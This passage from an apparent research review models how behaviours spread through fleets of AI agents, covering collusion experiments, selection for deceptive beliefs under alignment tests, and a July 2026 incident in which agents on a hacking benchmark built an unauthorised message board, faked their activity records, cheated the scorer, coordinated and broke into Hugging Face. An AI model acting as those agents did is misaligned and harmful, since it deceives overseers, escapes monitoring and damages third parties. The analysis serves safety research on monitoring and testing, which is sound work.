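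### Twelve agents and 512 agents

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether cooperation survives selection. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found that cooperation usually persisted in the 12-agent Moran populations mentioned at the start. In the February 2026 version of their study, Willis and colleagues used 512 agents and reported that newer models tended to produce worse group outcomes when agents put their own gain first. Zúñiga Bolívar noted the tension and left open whether population size or the copying rule explained it.

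In the smaller study, four models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 populations per condition for each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When populations started with four agents of each type, aggressive agents took over the population in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations, and neutral agents in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents took over in 12% to 65% of runs, still below the 67% expected by chance.

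Mistakes weakened this protection. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed and eight agents started as aggressive, the aggressive agents won 52% to 77% of runs. Their win rate exceeded 67% in three combinations, two with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. No population started with just one variant agent, so the study measures competition between established groups rather than invasion.

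The larger study differed in much more than N:

| | Zúñiga Bolívar | Willis and colleagues, February version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 12 | 512 |
| Agents per game | 2 | 4 or 64 |
| Rounds per game | 1,000 | 20 |
| Competing types | Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies from one model | Selfish and public-spirited strategies from six models |
| Copying | One agent at a time, in proportion to payoff | All but the top 64 agents at once, in proportion to payoff |
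| New variants | None | 10% chance of a change with each copy |
| End of a run | One type has all 12 places | One setup reaches 75%, or 200 generations pass |

Two-player games help cooperators because a cooperator can respond directly to its partner's defection. In a group of 64, punishing one defector also hurts everyone else. Contributors get less back in larger groups, too. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 points from its own contribution in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

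Willis and colleagues' results suggest that group size matters. In a game about sharing a renewable resource, with a population of 512, public-spirited setups came out ahead in all 100 runs with groups of four and in none with groups of 64. If half the population is public-spirited, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four is entirely public-spirited, and such groups earn the most and are copied often. A group of 64 would almost always include selfish agents.

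The current version uses the pairwise imitation described earlier. In the resource game, when each agent played 16 games per generation, public-spirited setups made up 54% of the population with groups of four and 20% with groups of 64.

Increasing only the population size in the smaller study should make cooperation safer from takeover by aggressive agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plain prompt, a cooperative agent earned 2.98 with another cooperative agent and 1.89 with an aggressive one. An aggressive agent earned 1.89 with a cooperative agent and 1.00 with another aggressive one. If payoffs alone determine success, the general formula gives one aggressive agent among 11 cooperators a 0.2% chance of taking over, compared with 8.3% for a neutral variant. In a population of 512, the aggressive agent's chance would be practically zero.

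Population size changes which type initially earns more in the combination most favourable to aggression, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world scenario. In a population of 12, the eight aggressive agents would earn 1.43 each on average and the two cooperative ones 1.33. In a very large population with the same shares, aggressive agents would earn 1.42 and cooperative ones 1.43. The difference between the two population sizes again arises because no agent meets itself.

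The two studies also made different comparisons. Zúñiga Bolívar asked whether a model's cooperative strategies beat its own aggressive ones. Willis and colleagues compared older and newer models in groups with fixed numbers of selfish and public-spirited agents, without any selection. A newer model could write cooperative strategies that win in pairs and also selfish strategies that do more damage in large groups. In the current version of their paper, Willis and colleagues compare only three recent models and no longer conclude that newer models do worse.

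This evidence is therefore not enough to attribute the difference to population size. To isolate the effect of population size, researchers would have to run the same game with the same copying rule at both sizes, keeping the number of agents per game fixed.

A test can also mislead if its groups are too small, no matter how many groups it includes. In a game where at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, GPT-5 Mini's strategies did reasonably well in groups of four but extremely badly in groups of 16 or more. Some strategies relied on players taking turns to contribute, although the players had no way to agree on a rota, and defected when others did not follow it.

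### Imitation that tips a group of eight

Agents can also imitate one another without being copied or replaced. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of eight agents running Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, all eight chose at the same time whether to collude. If enough of them did, everyone's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw all the choices and the result.

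When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 35.7% with GRPO, which rewards the better answers in a batch. In later rounds, collusion rose again when two or four colluders were enough. When success required six or eight, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero. In one group of GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

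The first round matters because an early success encourages imitation, and its chance depends on group size. Suppose agents choose independently at these initial rates and collusion always requires half the group:

| Agents | First-round success after DPO | First-round success after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78% | 31% |
| 80 | about 92% | below 1% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | practically 0 |

With eight agents, both kinds of training seem to give partial protection. If the measured rates were exact, a large fleet would almost always fail in the first round after DPO and almost never after the other training. But the rates are too imprecise to support that forecast. They correspond to 43, 32 and 20 colluders out of 56 decisions, which is the number of decisions that one round in each of seven groups would provide. With so few decisions, the true rate after DPO could be anywhere from about 44% to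 69%, so it could be above or below the required half.

The result also depends on whether the harmful act needs a fixed number of agents or a fixed share of the fleet, and a tester has to know which before extending the result to a larger fleet. If any four agents could collude successfully, a fleet of 50,000 would almost certainly contain enough colluders even if only one agent in 1,000 was willing.

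In a second experiment, Han and colleagues had eight agents bargain over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Agents broke their roles more often when the sides were very uneven, such as one against seven, than when they were five against three. The main measure was whether at least one agent broke its role in any round. The chance of this rises with the number of agents even if they do not influence each other, so the average share of agents that break their roles would be easier to compare across group sizes.

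Agents' behavior can also drift without imitation. Han and colleagues tested agents alone, rewarding them for correct answers but deducting more when they used a coding tool. A smaller Qwen model, trained with GRPO to use the tool, initially did so on 57% of hard problems. When it faced a hard problem after solving four easy ones and still had its notes on them, it used the tool only 17% of the time. A fleet whose agents all had this experience would change together, whatever its size, much as frequent rewriting changed Chassang's farms. A long enough test of single agents could reveal the change.

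### Selection by alignment tests

Developers also select models by testing them for alignment and building on those that score well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process without running language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has two numbers, an alignment signal for its effect on the test score and a true value for its effect on the world. A deceptive belief has a positive alignment signal and a negative true value.

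The simulation draws each new generation from the models in the previous one. A model with test score F is chosen with probability proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection. Offspring are exact copies in the simpler versions, but in others some of their beliefs may be replaced with new ones. The main text doesn't give a population size. Its experiments instead vary test quality, selection strength and the mix of beliefs.

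When signal and value were unrelated, the share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from a quarter to about 35%, averaged over 50 runs. When the two were perfectly correlated, no deceptive beliefs remained. In another set of runs, 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive cluster at the start, and 32% were deceptive at the end. Comparing those two figures exaggerates the increase, because some beliefs from the other clusters were deceptive too.

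Swapping in new beliefs gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, it raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the true value stayed slightly negative. Gradually improving the test's ability to detect true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores. Combining this improvement with new beliefs and regularly updated questions cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Updating only the questions lowered the models' true value.

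Eicher did not vary the number of candidates, but it would matter in such a process. Suppose test score and true value are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and a developer keeps only the top scorer. Among 50 models, the winner's score is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above average and its true value about 1.1. Among 50,000, the figures are about 4.2 and 2.1. The larger search finds a better model on average, but the gap between the winner's score and its true value nearly doubles.

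## How variants spread in deployed fleets

Most of the takeover formulas assume that each agent becomes a variant independently, that the population changes a few agents at a time, and that a behaviour spreads when someone copies the agent that has it. Fleets often violate all three. Thousands of agents may run the same model, one update can replace them all, and a shared file can pass on a behaviour after the agent that wrote it has stopped. In the best-documented example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

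### Many copies of one model

Agents with the same weights tend to respond to the same input in the same way. A variant may therefore be a state that a single document triggers in thousands of copies at once, which would violate the assumption that trials are independent.

Suppose all 50,000 agents in a fleet read a shared file, and on 1% of days something in it turns 20% of the agents into variants until the next day. On average, 100 agents are variants. A forecast that treats agents as independent would predict about 80 to 120 variants every day. But there would be none on 99 days out of 100 and about 10,000 on the other. If the variant needs a 15% share to succeed, the forecast would give it almost no chance of ever reaching that share, but the variant would reach it three or four times a year.

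The same forecast would overestimate the chance that a test contains a variant. If variants were independent, a one-day test of 50 agents would have about a 10% chance of containing one. With the shared file, the chance is 1%, and adding agents does not raise it, so the tester needs more days and more files. By the rule of three, it would take 300 test days without the trigger to show that it occurs on fewer than 1% of days.

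For a variant that needs no minimum share, the forecast can err in the opposite direction. If 100 copies arrived independently each day and each had a 1% chance of taking hold, at least one would take hold on 63% of days. If 10,000 copies arrived together on one day in 100, at least one would take hold on only 1% of days.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two ways that many agents can start behaving badly at once. They may pass a bad idea to one another, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, may affect each of them separately. A tester needs to know which agents read which others' messages to forecast the first, and how many agents read the same material, even if they never communicate, to forecast the second.

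### Updates that replace the whole fleet

Under the Moran process, which replaces agents one at a time, a variant with a 1% disadvantage has practically no chance of taking over a fleet of 10,000. But if the operator mistakes it for an improvement and ships it as an update, it takes over in one step. Its chance then depends on how well the operator compares a few candidate versions, and a larger fleet doesn't reduce it. A forecast based on the Moran process therefore underestimates how likely harmful variants are to spread. It also predicts that a change will take hundreds of generations when it may take an afternoon.

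Training can put a rare behaviour into such an update. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident traces the message board back to training runs in May. Some agents left notes in a shared store of software packages, and others found the notes and began to reply, although OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. Such channels were rare, but training reinforced their use. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious forms became much more common. Every copy of the finished model could then have a tendency that first appeared in a few runs.

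Central control can also remove a variant faster than the models of spread allow. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down almost all work that used the family of AI models behind most of the attack, regardless of how many agents had picked up the behaviour. It then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on July 29. Removing only the place where a behaviour is stored is less reliable. OpenAI erased all the messages when it replaced the package store on July 6, but agents had set up new boards by July 8. The new agents ran a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier board.

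### Behaviour that spreads as text

Successful farms in Chassang's economy leave copies of themselves, but the agents in the July incident passed on discoveries, requests and habits by writing them down. Agents can also pass these on through long-term memory or skill files, which hold instructions an agent loads when needed.

Agents can pick up a behaviour from text they read, as well as by being copied from an agent that already has it. Forecasts that assume copying is the only route therefore give speeds of spread that are far too low. In the Moran process, which makes this assumption, a variant gains at most one copy per step, whereas a single post can change every agent that reads it.

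A behaviour can also persist after the agents that showed it have stopped. In July, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for others. An agent that stops leaves no copies, so this behaviour would soon have disappeared if it spread only through copying agents. It continued because the requests and results stayed on the board. An operator who stops every agent that shows a behaviour may therefore see it again in the next group that reads the same files.

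But agents pass on behaviour less reliably through text than through copying. A copied agent keeps all its instructions, while an agent that reads a note may ignore it or adopt only part of it. A model that assumes perfect copying can therefore overestimate how far a behaviour spreads through text.

### How the July attack spread

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They studied a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, not using them to serve customers.

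Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Of the agents later involved in the attack, about 95% ran an unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way.

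Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others could see it. Other agents found the request and replied, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Several behaviours spread through the board, at very different speeds and to very different extents:

| Behaviour | First appeared | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Posting on the main board | Late July 8 | 53 agents after three hours, 76 after six, about 1,200 by July 13 |
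| Faking entries in their own activity records | July 9 | At least 30 agents by the end of the day, at least 96 by July 13 |
| Signing messages to prove who wrote them | Morning of July 13 | 19 agents within two and a half hours, no more that day |
| Attacking Hugging Face | July 10–11 | From about 20% to over 90% of agents on the board |

Early agents passed their work directly to later ones. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent later handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traceable to the new agent. A forecast that gave every agent the same influence would have underestimated this agent's influence.

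Useful habits could also fail at first. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and its mailbox slowly came into use. Roughly eight hours after that, an agent looked at a third mailbox and copied the idea within minutes. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. A test that followed only the first mailbox would have wrongly suggested that the idea could not spread.

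By the time of the attack, the agents already knew how to produce the hidden strings without solving their tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the strings, and many hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent posted working login details for the site. At about 04:40 on July 11, the same agent found a way to read private data, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that hundreds of agents were using the method within hours.

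The figure of over 90% covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. It excludes agents that never found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents OpenAI launched used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. The behaviour therefore spread to most of the agents that shared the board but remained rare in the fleet as a whole.

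At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents in the attack stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The final count of 700 therefore does not show how far the spread would have gone without these interruptions.

### Agents that held back

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious. A second agent kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent complied.

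Refusal can spread too, as it did on Microsoft's test platform after one agent published a statement about privacy. In the July incident, the veto changed another agent's behaviour because it was on the board. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A tester could give agents a reporting channel and plant a few that use it, to see whether other agents start reporting too.

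### Peer influence or a shared incentive

Anderson argues that the incident shows misbehaviour can be highly correlated, so that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a certain context, others are likely to follow. Some agents explicitly cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But the agents also ran almost the same model, faced the same kind of task and had the same reason to cheat, so many might have misbehaved without influencing one another. Anderson acknowledges part of this objection, noting that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

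The evidence suggests that a shared cause explains why most of the agents on the board got there. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

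The board's growth supports the same conclusion. If each user had kept recruiting others at the rate of the first three hours, the 53 agents would have become about 2,800 after six hours, but there were only 76. Many later users arrived when OpenAI launched new batches of agents. One would expect this if a limited supply of stuck agents found the board by searching the same places.

Agents also created such channels repeatedly. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, counts at least six in this incident, including one that started about five hours before the main board but was never as popular. Agents could have invented these channels without learning the idea from one another. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across separate test runs, so the tendency is not unique to OpenAI's models. Anderson suspects that both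 companies train agents to work with helpers in similar ways.

A shared incentive also explains much of why agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The categories could overlap, and 97 agents wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 had received an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

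But the incentive had existed for days, so it cannot explain why participation jumped from 20% to over 90% soon after one agent posted a method that worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Some agents also gave up their own runs to help the group, although several of them believed they had already failed.

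Most plausibly, the shared task and incentive made agents willing to cheat, while the board determined what they did and when. To measure the two effects separately, a tester would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a working board. Neither investigation reports such an experiment.

If agents misbehave only because of a common cause, the expected proportion that misbehaves is the same in a small test and a large fleet, provided both draw on the same tasks. If agents learn to misbehave from one another, the proportion also depends on how many of them can read the same messages.

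### What a smaller run could have shown

A test with 50 agents would probably have revealed their willingness to cheat, because about 11 of them would have had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI had already seen individual agents in training try to get around their restrictions when a task was impossible. But at July's rate of at most 6%, no more than about three of the 50 would have ended up on a message board.

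Three agents could exchange notes, but they could hardly have organised the attack. It relied on rare discoveries that became available to everyone. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems, and every agent on the board uses whatever one of them finds:

| Agents sharing a board | Chance that at least one finds a way in | Average number that can use it |
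|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| 1,200 | 70% | 840 |

Without a board, an average of 1.2 of the 1,200 agents would find a way in. With one, while discoveries are rare, the average number of agents able to use a discovery grows with the square of the group's size, because a larger group both makes more discoveries and has more members to use each one. Multiplying the result for 50 agents by 24 would therefore give a forecast of about 58 users among 1,200 agents, instead of 840.

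The test would also have had to last more than two days, since that is how long it took to get from the first message on the main board to the discovery that set off the mass attack. A 24-hour run with the same number of agents would have shown a busy message board and a great deal of cheating, but no intrusion into Hugging Face.

Results from these agents may not apply to agents that serve customers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the benchmark. If the number of agents willing to share a board also fell by a factor of 100, from 1,200 to 12, the average number able to use a discovery in the example above would fall from 840 to about 0.14. But a fleet 100 times as large would again contain 1,200 willing agents, and if they could all reach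 the same board, the reduction would be lost. A safeguard that looks strong when measured per agent can therefore be too weak for a very large fleet.

### Testing and monitoring at fleet scale

Developers publish little about tests of agents in groups. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in the system cards that companies release with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The other example was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Neither tests whether a rare behaviour spreads through thousands of agents.

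OpenAI plans to expand its training and evaluations for interactions between agents, and to make agents more resistant to messages from unverified sources. The plan does not give the number of agents these evaluations will include. It allows research models to resume one type of work at a time, under restrictions and monitoring, but includes no steps for enlarging a fleet.

The plan is more specific about monitoring. OpenAI is extending systems that read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. A serious warning should reach staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs will be one trigger for escalation. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of a given agent or task at once.

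Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to stop the board early, since the board took three hours to gather 53 posters. It would have left little time on July 11, when participation began to climb about 80 minutes after the key discovery. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Detection alone would not have been enough, however. One OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff investigating a security alert linked it to agents using an improvised board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how significant the board was. An alert about one agent's action may look minor, so monitors should also track how many agents use a channel and how quickly that number is growing.

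Anderson recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. Two monitors that each miss 10% of problems independently would together miss only 1%, whereas two copies of one model might miss the same 10%. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar risk when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which other copies of it had taken part. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but could not be sure that they would have noticed.

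METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The most useful records for predicting spread would show which agents read a message, which of those then changed their behaviour, and how many agents made the same change without reading it.

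A staged rollout could provide such records before a fleet reaches full size, but the size of each step matters. In the earlier example of a channel that everyone reads, the reproduction number was 0.001 times the number of agents. If a company went from 500 agents to 5,000 in one step, the reproduction number would rise from 0.5 to 5, and the first large outbreak would reach more than 99% of the fleet. If the company instead doubled the fleet at each step, it could see its first large outbreak at 2,000 agents, affecting about 1,600 of them. Each stage would also have to last long enough for agents to find shared channels and start using them.

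If the company replaces an old version with a new one in stages, the early stages show only how the new version behaves while it is rare. A version that needs a 20% share to do well could look harmless at 1% and 10% of the fleet, then start to outperform the old one when the company raises its share to 50%. Before that step, the company could test the new version in a separate group where half the agents use it.
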